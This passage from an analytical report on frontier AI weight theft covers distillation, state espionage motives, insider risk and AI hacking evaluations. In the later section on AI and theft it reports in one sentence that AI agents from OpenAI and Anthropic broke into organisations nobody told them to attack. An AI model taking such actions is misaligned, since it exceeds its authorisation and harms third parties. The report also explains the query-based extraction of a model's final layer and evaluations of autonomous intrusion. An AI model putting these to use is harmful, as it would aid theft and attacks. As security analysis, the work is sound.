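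Those 28.8 billion tokens would be less than 0.3 percent of the example figure of 10 trillion for training a whole model. That would be far too few to build a frontier model from scratch, so they would mainly help a company that already had a strong model, such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

A student model learns well from its teacher's answers when they clearly show a skill, such as how to break a programming task into steps, when to use a tool or how to lay out a proof. But it won't pick up the teacher's knowledge of subjects nobody asked about, and it may copy the style of good answers without being able to solve new problems. Developers of commercial models often hide or summarise the models' reasoning, which removes some of the most useful training material. The answers also don't show how the teacher was built, so the company training the student has to repeat the process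 when a better model comes out, if the developer hasn't closed the company's accounts.

Stolen weights avoid most of these limits, but a company has to compare that advantage with the risks of theft. If distillation provides even half the benefit for under a million dollars, few companies would commit a crime to get the rest.

Answers can also reveal some of the weights themselves. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. A language model's last layer takes *d* numbers, which we can call *h*, and multiplies them by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a list of scores, *s*, with one score for each possible token:

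*s* = *Wh*.

Babbage had about 50,000 possible tokens, but *d* was only 2,048. Its lists of scores could therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many questions the team asked. The team found *d* by collecting more than 2,048 lists and counting the independent patterns in them. From the same patterns, it recovered *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

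The method doesn't extend to the rest of the model because the earlier layers aren't related to the scores by a single multiplication. The last layer is also a tiny part of a large model. With 200,000 tokens and a *d* of 10,000, it would have 2 billion weights, or 0.2 percent of a trillion-weight model. The attack is historically important because it proved that a public interface can leak exact weights, but nobody has publicly shown how to get a whole frontier model this way.

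### Should companies restrict foreign staff?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a security vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. The best argument for restrictions is that a government can put pressure on people whose parents or siblings live under its control. An employee who is honest when hired may still come under that pressure later.

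But such restrictions would have missed people in the known cases. A rule against staff on temporary visas would have missed both Ding and Alfozan, who were permanent residents at the time of the alleged conduct. A rule against Chinese nationals would have covered Ding but not Alfozan. Abouammo was an American citizen when he worked for Twitter, so no rule about foreigners would have stopped him.

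Restrictions would also exclude many innocent people for each spy. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 from a country that worries the government, and that one in 500 of that group is willing to steal for a foreign state, compared with one in 4,000 of everyone else. Removing the whole group would remove two of the three expected thieves, along with 998 innocent people. If the company instead gave access to the weights only to the 100 people whose jobs most require it, the expected number of thieves among them would be 0.06. That figure is too low, because a real spy would try hard to become one of the 100, but the company would keep its researchers.

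Losing Chinese researchers could itself be a security problem. Some who could no longer work for an American developer would take what they know to a competitor in China. Those who stayed might become less willing to report a threat against their family if they thought they would lose their jobs for it. American law also generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent.

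Companies could reasonably run closer checks on the few people who can copy the weights, regularly asking all of them questions, including about foreign contacts, debts and outside business. If Google had done this with the engineers who had access to its supercomputer designs, it might have discovered Ding's two Chinese companies while he still worked there.

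## Would China try to steal American models?

China would probably try to steal an American model's weights if its leaders thought the model was very important and couldn't get the same abilities more easily. Its intelligence services have the skill to try and a long record of stealing technology. But Chinese developers have so far stayed fairly close to the frontier in easier and safer ways, and there is no public evidence that China has taken a frontier model's weights.

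### Motive and means

American intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn. In March 2026 they called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These descriptions come from a rival, but they are close to the plan Beijing published in 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

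The main obstacle for Chinese AI developers is a shortage of advanced chips. Anthropic, which competes with them and supports tight American controls on chip exports, calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Stolen weights would partly make up for the shortage, because the American developer has already done the training. A Chinese lab could have the model within days, whereas training an equivalent might take many months and much of the lab's computing power.

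China has tried to steal American technology before. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university, then asked him about the company's jet engine fan blades. The FBI found out, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he went to Belgium to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The US Justice Department has also charged Chinese military officers, and hackers who allegedly worked with the ministry, with breaking into companies. Most of them have never faced trial because they are in China.

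Chinese hackers have also succeeded against well-resourced targets. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities, and used it to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board reported the following year that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. A frontier developer that keeps its weights in a commercial cloud depends on similar keys.

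China has some advantages over most other states in stealing and using American models. Many parts in American data centres come from China, which could give its spies a way in. Chinese law also requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, so the government could order a leading lab to run or adapt a stolen model. On any reasonable reading of RAND's scale, China is one of the few states that could mount an OC5 operation.

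### What officials and security companies have reported

The public evidence that Chinese hackers target technology companies is good, but the evidence that they are after model weights is thin.

CrowdStrike (2026), an American cybersecurity company, attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector to groups linked to China. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026, and the sector includes makers of hardware, chips and software. CrowdStrike didn't name the targeted companies, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many were AI developers. The percentage also leaves out any intrusions that CrowdStrike missed or couldn't attribute.

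In its online summary, CrowdStrike infers from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". It goes further in its press release, saying outright that the groups are escalating their espionage to steal AI capabilities they "cannot build fast enough on their own". The examples in the summary fit the more cautious claim better. One group repeatedly targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Another tried passwords against more than 340 organisations, most of them American. A third broke into North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike adds that such groups also use technology companies to reach their customers, in which case the hackers may not be interested in AI at all.

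The firmest official accusations are about distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused entities based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI gave details in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They stated as fact that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They were less certain about the state's part, saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which would not mean that the government ordered the campaigns.

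The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

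Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI security, makes the strongest claim about weights. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), the company found that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably already provide access" to vital intellectual property, including weights. Arnold, a political scientist, says Gladstone's researchers had extraordinary inside access, which gives the claim some credibility. But he gives no example of stolen weights. The attack he does describe uses the electricity consumed by a small model's hardware to reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights.

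Arnold also quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray, who said that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. That would be about 730 a year, but these investigations cover every industry and kind of spying, and many find nothing. The Ding case also doesn't show that the state was behind the theft, since the judge threw out the espionage convictions.

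### Why weights might not be a priority

China already has strong models. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Because the gap between open and closed models is probably four to eight months, a theft would usually gain China that much time or less. Engineers would need some of that time to get the stolen model working on Chinese chips and software.

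Distillation offers part of the same benefit with much less risk. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it significantly shortens Chinese companies' development time and reduces their training costs. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by July. If the agencies are right, a Chinese developer used a new American model's answers within weeks of its release. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close because of talented staff, loopholes in export controls and distillation. It does not mention stolen weights, although it would have an obvious interest in doing so if it thought they mattered.

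A stolen model would also be of little use for one of China's apparent aims, which is to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes publishing weights as a state-supported Chinese strategy for doing this. China couldn't easily publish a stolen American model under a Chinese name, because the American developer could download a copy and might recognise it.

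Research know-how may be worth more than model weights to a country that is short of chips. A method that halves the computing power needed for training is as useful to a lab as doubling its chips, and unlike stolen weights, it stays useful for later models.

The chip shortage gives China a good reason not to steal a model to sell to the public, but it wouldn't prevent the state from using a stolen model itself. Serving a million people at once would take 160,000 accelerators in the earlier example, and China would probably rather use those for its own models. An intelligence agency that wanted 1,000 copies, enough to run 100,000 tasks at the same time, would need 16,000 accelerators, at 16 per copy. These would cost about $420 million a year at the rent assumed earlier, which China could afford for hacking, intelligence analysis or military research.

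China's strongest reason for restraint may be the damage it would suffer if the company discovered the theft. The United States could tighten its chip controls, impose sanctions or try to sabotage Chinese data centres. The theft could also wreck the talks on AI that the two governments agreed to hold in 2026. Above all, American developers would look for spies in their networks and among their staff. If Chinese intelligence has been collecting a company's research secrets for years, it would risk losing that access for the sake of weights that lose most of their value within months.

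These arguments make it unlikely that China would routinely steal every new frontier model, but they are less convincing against an occasional attempt. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so even a low-priority target may get one. Spies who set out to collect research secrets may also gain access to the weights, and might then copy them simply because they could.

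### What would make a theft more likely

If American models were two years ahead of Chinese ones, China would have far more to gain from stealing the weights, and fewer alternatives. The gap might grow because of chip controls, or because American developers kept their best models for internal use.

Better defences against distillation could have the same effect. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If this works, Chinese labs will lose one of their cheapest ways of keeping up, and theft will become more attractive. Blocking distillation is still worthwhile, but a company that does it should expect more interest in its weights and protect them accordingly.

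China might also steal a model with important military or hacking abilities, even if it was only slightly better at everything else. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. But if Chen believes that American models could find flaws in China's power stations or telephone networks, he has a good defensive reason to want a copy, because his staff could use it to find those flaws first.

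Distillation is a poor way to copy a model with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers give only selected customers access to those abilities, so there are fewer accounts through which to collect answers, and developers would watch the answers more closely. China would therefore have most reason to steal the models it would find hardest to copy legally or semi-legally.

AI that greatly speeds up AI research would add the most to the incentive to steal. In the earlier example, a few months with a stolen model of that kind could save more than a year of work. A state that expected AI to speed up research this much might accept sanctions and the loss of its spies, particularly if it thought it would soon be unable to catch up with the leader. In a crisis over Taiwan, the threat of retaliation might do little to deter theft anyway, since China and the United States would already be punishing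 each other.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It is a forecast written as a story, so it can show how well-informed people imagine the operation, but it isn't evidence that China is planning one.

OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. Chinese spies have long been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets, and China's leaders think they could steal the weights too. But they expect OpenBrain to notice the theft and improve its security, so they may get only one chance and have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

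Whether China would do better to steal a model now or wait a year depends partly on how much security improves in the meantime. Suppose that it has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model now, and that next year's model will be worth twice as much. If better security cuts the chance to 30 percent by then, waiting is slightly better, because its expected value is 0.6 (0.3 × 2), compared with 0.5 for acting now. If the chance will fall to 20 percent, the expected value of waiting is only 0.4, and China would do better to act immediately. A company that announces a big improvement in security a year in advance could therefore lead China to steal a model sooner.

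In the story, China waits for Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's progress in AI methods. In February 2027, China uses an insider's privileged access to steal the model's weights. The thieves work quickly and make little effort to hide, and a monitoring system detects the transfer too late. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already isolated much of its computing power from outside networks.

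The authors thought it was a toss-up whether China would go on to steal a later model as well. They left a second theft out, partly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make it much harder, and partly because DeepCent was only two or three months behind by then and had less to gain. The same group, the AI Futures Project, kept the theft in a later variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which DeepCent starts more than six months behind and China has spies in every leading American AI company.

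The story relies on OpenBrain's security being good enough to stop criminals but not a leading state, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The security forecast published with the scenario also uses this scale. A company that reached SL4 before it built a model like Agent-2 would be a much harder target, and China might fail or decide not to try.

China also needs an insider with the right access. The RAND experts thought that a state could very probably recruit or place someone at a poorly protected company if the operation were a top priority, as this one surely would be. But few employees have the right access, and a company can restrict it to even fewer.

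The thieves in the story don't try to hide, so they need to copy the weights quickly. Over a fast data centre connection, they could finish before anyone had worked out what the alarm meant. A theft like this would fail if the company capped the connection so tightly that copying took weeks.

In the story, China's decision to steal Agent-2 depends mostly on the assumption that the model triples the speed of research. That speedup explains why China's leaders accept near-certain detection and why a lead of a few months is worth an international crisis. DeepCent must also have enough chips to run many copies of Agent-2 and test its ideas, or it will get much less than a threefold gain. If AI only makes researchers somewhat more productive, the story's China would do better to keep its spies hidden and continue collecting research secrets.

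### Chinese denials and American spying

China denies that it supports hacking. After CrowdStrike published its findings in June 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China "opposes hacking activities" and fights them under the law, Claims Journal reports. The spokesperson also rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Chinese state media present American suspicion of Chinese AI as political. Chinese industry experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) attribute a congressional inquiry to fear of losing technological dominance, although that inquiry concerned an American company's use of Chinese models, not theft.

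The denials are weak evidence, because governments nearly always deny spying, whether or not they are doing it. American silence about spying on China is weak evidence too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, indicated that the agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei and obtained internal emails and the source code of some products. Others indicated that British intelligence had hacked Belgacom, a telephone company in Belgium, which is an ally of Britain.

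A 2014 presidential directive allows American spies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. This distinction is much less useful for a frontier model than for jet engines or solar panels, because a model is both a commercial product and a possible military tool. American spies could probably justify stealing one from a Chinese lab under the directive.

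American agencies would have less reason to steal Chinese models than China has to steal American ones, since Chinese developers publish many of their weights and American models are generally better. Unreleased Chinese models could still be worth stealing, especially any built for military use. The agencies would also want to know how many chips Chinese labs have, how they train their models and how closely they work with the armed forces. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex of its report to the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

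There is no public evidence that the United States or its allies have taken weights from a Chinese lab. But the September warning about distillation came partly from the NSA, whose main work is electronic espionage, and it specifies which American models' answers went into particular Chinese models. American developers could have worked some of this out from their customer records. Those records wouldn't directly show what a Chinese company did with the answers, so some of the information may have come from spying on Chinese companies.

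## Would North Korea, Russia, Iran or other states try?

Russia and North Korea both have hackers who could plausibly steal a frontier model, and neither has much left to lose from further American sanctions. But North Korea probably earns far more by stealing cryptocurrency than it could by selling a model, and Russia has too few chips to make full use of one. Iran is less capable, and rich Gulf states can buy most of what they might steal. None of these states is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

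### Why "rogue state" predicts little

American officials began using the term "rogue states" in the 1990s for governments they accused of supporting terrorism, seeking weapons of mass destruction and ignoring international rules. The usual list was North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Cuba.

The label mainly reflects how Washington sees a government. It groups North Korea, whose hackers steal billions of dollars, with Cuba, which has no comparable record, and leaves out rich American partners with plenty of chips. To judge whether a state would steal a model, it is more useful to ask what it wants the model for, how good its hackers are, whether it has the hardware and what it could still lose if caught. The answers in this table are rough judgements.

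| State | Main reason to want a model | Hacking skill | Hardware | What it could still lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Stealing money, spying | High | Very little at home | Little, apart from China's goodwill |
| Russia | War, spying, harming a rival | Very high | Enough for its agencies | Little from sanctions |
| Iran | Hacking and military use | Moderate | Little | A lot, because others can bomb it |
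| Gulf states | Less dependence on foreign suppliers | Moderate, partly bought | Plenty | Chip supplies and American protection |
| The developer's own government | Security work, or control of the model | High in the United States | Plenty | Trust, and possibly a court case |

### What North Korea already earns

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI (2024) had already linked the group to a $308 million theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, and in 2025 it blamed the group for taking $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange.

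President Trump was less sure that North Korea was behind the Binance theft, telling reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). North Korea denies hacking for money, and its foreign ministry called American accusations "absurd slander" in March, according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

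TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* estimates that the country stole $7.4 billion in 2026, up to 30 October, and $12.8 billion since 2017. These figures imply about $5.4 billion before 2026, but Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, had counted over $6.7 billion by late 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*.

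Either way, selling a model would earn far less than the biggest of these thefts. If a buyer paid the $100 million that Banerjee guesses, North Korea would have to sell 63 copies to match the Binance theft. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents, and the five largest brought in $9.1 billion, so the other 95 averaged about $39 million. A sale at Banerjee's price would earn more than most of those, but the hackers would need a buyer, which they don't need for cryptocurrency.

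A stolen model would probably have few buyers. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would pay for one, which mostly means China, and China may be able to steal the model on its own. North Korea would have few scruples about selling, since it has sold missiles to Iran and helped Syria build a nuclear reactor. But it might earn more by keeping the model and using it to find flaws in the software of banks and exchanges. At the 2025 rate of about $2 billion a year, North Korea's thefts bring in about $670 million every four months. A model that raised this by 15 percent would earn as much in four months as a $100 million sale, and North Korea would still have the model.

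### Could North Korea run the model?

At the rent assumed earlier, one copy of the trillion-weight model would cost about $420,000 a year to run. North Korea can easily afford that, but it can't legally buy or rent the chips. Its hackers would have to rent them abroad through front companies or install the model on somebody else's servers, as other criminals have done. Either method would work for a few copies, but they could lose access at any time.

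Kimsuky, a hacking group that spies for the North Korean government, may already be running AI models on its own computers. KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* cites the South Korean security company Genians, which found that the group had built language-model tools that could help it automate attacks and analyse stolen material. The hackers had set up Ollama and GPT4All, two programs for running models locally, so they could process confidential documents without sending them to an outside company. Nobody has independently verified these findings, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Północnokoreańscy hakerzy budują zaplecze AI. Wykorzystują lokalne modele językowe*. If they are right, Kimsuky wants the privacy that stolen weights would provide, but it can already get that from free models.

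### False employees and poisoned software

North Korea also sends IT workers into foreign companies under false identities, usually in remote jobs. Accomplices keep the workers' company laptops switched on at "laptop farms" in the company's country, so that the workers seem to be there. In October 2026 American authorities announced that they had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, in a scheme involving over 70 American companies. Eleven governments had warned in July that such workers might also steal data, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

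The security company Recorded Future studied one network of these workers, which used at least 22 fake identities and sent up to 60 applications a day. It got into at least 10 organisations, where workers recorded internal meetings and took source code, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*. During interviews, they copied the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, including wrong ones.

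North Korea shows that a state can cheaply place many people in companies, at least where the employer never meets the worker. Reaching a frontier model's weights this way would be much harder, because a developer would presumably want to meet in person anyone who has access to them. Most of the fake workers also seem to be there for the salary. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) describes hackers who work at Western technology companies and send their pay to the regime.

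Researchers have attributed to North Korea two attacks in 2026 on software that AI developers use. On 31 March, attackers released a tampered version of Axios, a widely used software library. An automated system at OpenAI downloaded it while preparing the company's Mac applications. That system had access to the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. The company thought it unlikely that anyone had stolen the certificates but replaced them anyway, according to Techzine's *OpenAI replaces certificates following Axios incident* (2026). In June, Microsoft linked a North Korean group to an attack on Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI agents (Palmer, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*, 2026).

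Neither attack seems to have been aimed at weights. Thousands of companies use Axios, so OpenAI was probably hit by accident. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that researchers expect the operatives to expand to financial firms next. Still, hackers who used the same route to get into a developer's build system while looking for money might find the weights nearby.

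A deliberate attempt by North Korea would probably be an OC4 operation. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, so an OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would cost more than its entire annual hacking budget. North Korea could cover that with the Binance money, but it couldn't quickly buy the years of secret research that such an operation also relies on.

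### Russia

Russia's hackers are among the best in the world. American intelligence agencies said in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that Russia had repeatedly broken into sensitive targets and had learned from the war in Ukraine how to combine hacking with military operations. In March 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting people's accounts on commercial messaging apps, which AI researchers also use.

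The SolarWinds operation, which researchers attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, shows how patient these hackers can be. They hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. They then chose just over 200 to break into, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and controlled each attack by hand. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months before anyone caught them. A frontier model could be trained and become obsolete in that time.

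Russia has much less hardware than China, and its leading developers, such as Sber and Yandex, are well behind the frontier. It can't legally import advanced American chips but seems to smuggle some in. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had shipped more than 1,000 advanced Dell servers to Russia. If each server held eight of the common 80-gigabyte accelerators, together they could run about 250 copies of the trillion-weight model. That would be too few to compete with OpenAI but enough for an intelligence agency to sort intercepted messages or search for software flaws.

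More sanctions would do little to deter Russia, because the United States and Europe have already cut off most of the trade they were willing to give up. They could still respond with cyberattacks or by sending Ukraine more weapons. Russia would also have to consider whether a stolen model was worth more than a free Chinese one, which it can use without provoking anyone.

Russia could also publish the weights to hurt the United States. According to American prosecutors, Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails in 2016 and released them partly through an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0. Russia denied it. Banerjee thinks states wouldn't publish weights because of the diplomatic consequences, but a secret passphrase would only reveal whose model it was, not who had stolen it, and prosecutors took two years to charge anyone over the emails.

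Russia would give up less than most thieves by publishing a stolen model, since it couldn't have made money from it anyway. The developer would lose its most valuable secret, and the US government would have to deal with whatever people did with an unguarded copy. But Russian companies would face the same problem, and Ukrainian hackers would be among the first to download the model. Publication therefore seems unlikely in ordinary times but more plausible in a crisis, particularly if the release would cause more embarrassment than danger.

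### Iran

The same American assessment in 2025 described Iran's hackers as increasingly skilled and willing to be aggressive. The clearest recent sign is an April 2026 warning from the FBI and other agencies that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other industrial equipment, across American critical infrastructure. Such attacks show an interest in disruption, but they reveal little about whether Iran could get into a well-defended AI company, because many of these controllers are old, poorly protected and connected to the internet.

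In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of research from universities and other organisations, partly for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That is about 15 times the size of the 2-terabyte model. But the hackers allegedly took the data from many victims over several years, mostly by tricking professors into giving up their passwords, so the case is poor evidence that they could copy one closely watched file.

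Iran would want a model mainly for hacking and military work, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks or analysing drone footage. Like China, it also has a defensive reason to want one. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the well-protected organisations that hackers have breached.

Iran has little to lose from sanctions, but unlike Russia and North Korea it has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If either country thought Iran was using a stolen model to prepare a major cyberattack or develop a weapon, it might bomb the data centre running the model. That gives Iran a good reason to use free models, or to get a stolen one quietly from someone else.

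### States that can buy access instead

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and, increasingly, the chips. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a leading AI company in each country. At 16 chips per copy, 35,000 chips could run more than 2,000 copies of the example model.

Rich states whose own hackers are less experienced can hire help. In 2021, three former US intelligence and military staff agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle charges that they had provided hacking services to the Emirati government through a local company. Nevo says most countries can reach OC4 at best, and a rich state could probably buy capabilities close to that level.

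It would rarely have a good reason to. An Abu Dhabi investment company owns part of OpenAI, Gulf governments can buy as much access to American models as they like, and they can pay researchers to come and build their own. A stolen model would offer them two extra things: nobody could switch it off, and nobody would see what they asked it. A government that wanted to track dissidents might value both. But an open-weight model offers the same, and a state caught stealing from an American company could lose its chip supplies and perhaps the military protection it relies on. (The Alfozan case doesn't show otherwise, since nobody has charged him with acting for Saudi Arabia.)

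If an American developer puts its weights in a Gulf data centre to serve local customers, the host government controls the land, the electricity and the police. It wouldn't need good hackers to get into the building, although encryption could still stop it from reading the weights. This is probably the most realistic way for a rich state with a small intelligence service to get frontier weights.

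Close American allies with stronger intelligence services, such as Israel, Britain and France, could attempt a theft with their own people, but they too would risk a great deal for something they can mostly buy.

### A developer's own government

A government that can give a company orders doesn't need to steal its model weights. RAND warns that its estimates, which assume a foreign thief, understate the risk from a company's own government. Chinese developers are the most obviously exposed, but American developers are also at risk.

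The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. A court would have to settle whether the law could force a company to hand over weights.

A court has already ordered a company to give up something comparable to model weights. In 2013, it required Lavabit, an email service, to hand over the encryption keys that protected all its customers. Lavabit's owner then closed the service and said he wasn't allowed to explain why. Like weights, the keys were a single small secret, and the company's other protections were useless once somebody else had them.

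American agencies have also taken data from American companies without asking. According to documents leaked by Snowden, the National Security Agency and its British partner tapped the cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. Google had been sending unencrypted data through some of those cables because it considered them private.

How much a lawful order to hand over weights matters depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. Giving them to an elected government under such an order is very different from losing them to a gang, but officials could use their copy for surveillance or hacking that the company had refused to support. A security team can do little about a valid court order, so protection would have to come mostly from law. Others could also try to steal the government's copy.

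### How one theft becomes several

In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole uranium centrifuge designs from a company in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to build nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Stolen weights are easier for a buyer to use, because running them takes only rented servers, while centrifuges are hard to build even with the designs.

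Allies might share a stolen model without selling it. Iran has supplied Russia with drones, and North Korea has sent it shells and soldiers, so Russia could offer them a model in partial return. It could do this without handing over the file, by running the model itself and letting its partners send questions, just as the original developer does with customers. That would limit the number of copies, but it would use some of Russia's scarce chips and let Russian officials see what its partners asked.

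A state that steals a model can also have it stolen. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had somehow obtained from the National Security Agency. American and British officials say that within months North Korea had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and Russia had used it in NotPetya, which cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Most governments that might steal a model are presumably worse at keeping secrets than the agency was.

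North Korean hackers have had the same problem. Rzeczpospolita cites a report by the news agency Yonhap that a representative of Kumio, an American security company, took 5 terabytes of data from their servers. That would be enough for two copies of the example model.

The risk of a further loss grows quickly with the number of holders. If each has a 10 percent chance of losing the file while it is still valuable, the risk is 10 percent with one holder and about 34 percent with four. Any of them might lose it to someone who would publish it.

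A model can spread only so far in this way before it becomes outdated. Khan was still selling his designs more than 20 years after he took them, but by the time a stolen model reached a third or fourth government, a free one might be just as good. Resale makes most sense soon after the theft, or for a model with a rare ability, such as hacking, that open models are slow to match.

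## How does AI change who could carry out a theft?

AI makes hacking faster and cheaper, so small groups can now attempt attacks that used to take a larger team. AI agents could also steal weights themselves. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. There is no public evidence that either change has led to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

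### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. A person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of AISI's results.

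In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

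A long attack requires a very reliable model. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30 percent of the time would have a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step. One that finished 60 percent of the time would have a 98.4 percent chance. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A frontier developer has both, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model could reach the developer's weights unnoticed. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

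AISI also estimates how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months (2.8-fold growth per year), and later every 4.7 months (5.9-fold). The newest models have exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

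Sceptics think people have exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, which is that the release of GPT-5.5 didn't cause a catastrophe even though it matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because developers restrict their use and criminals take time to adopt new tools.

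### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

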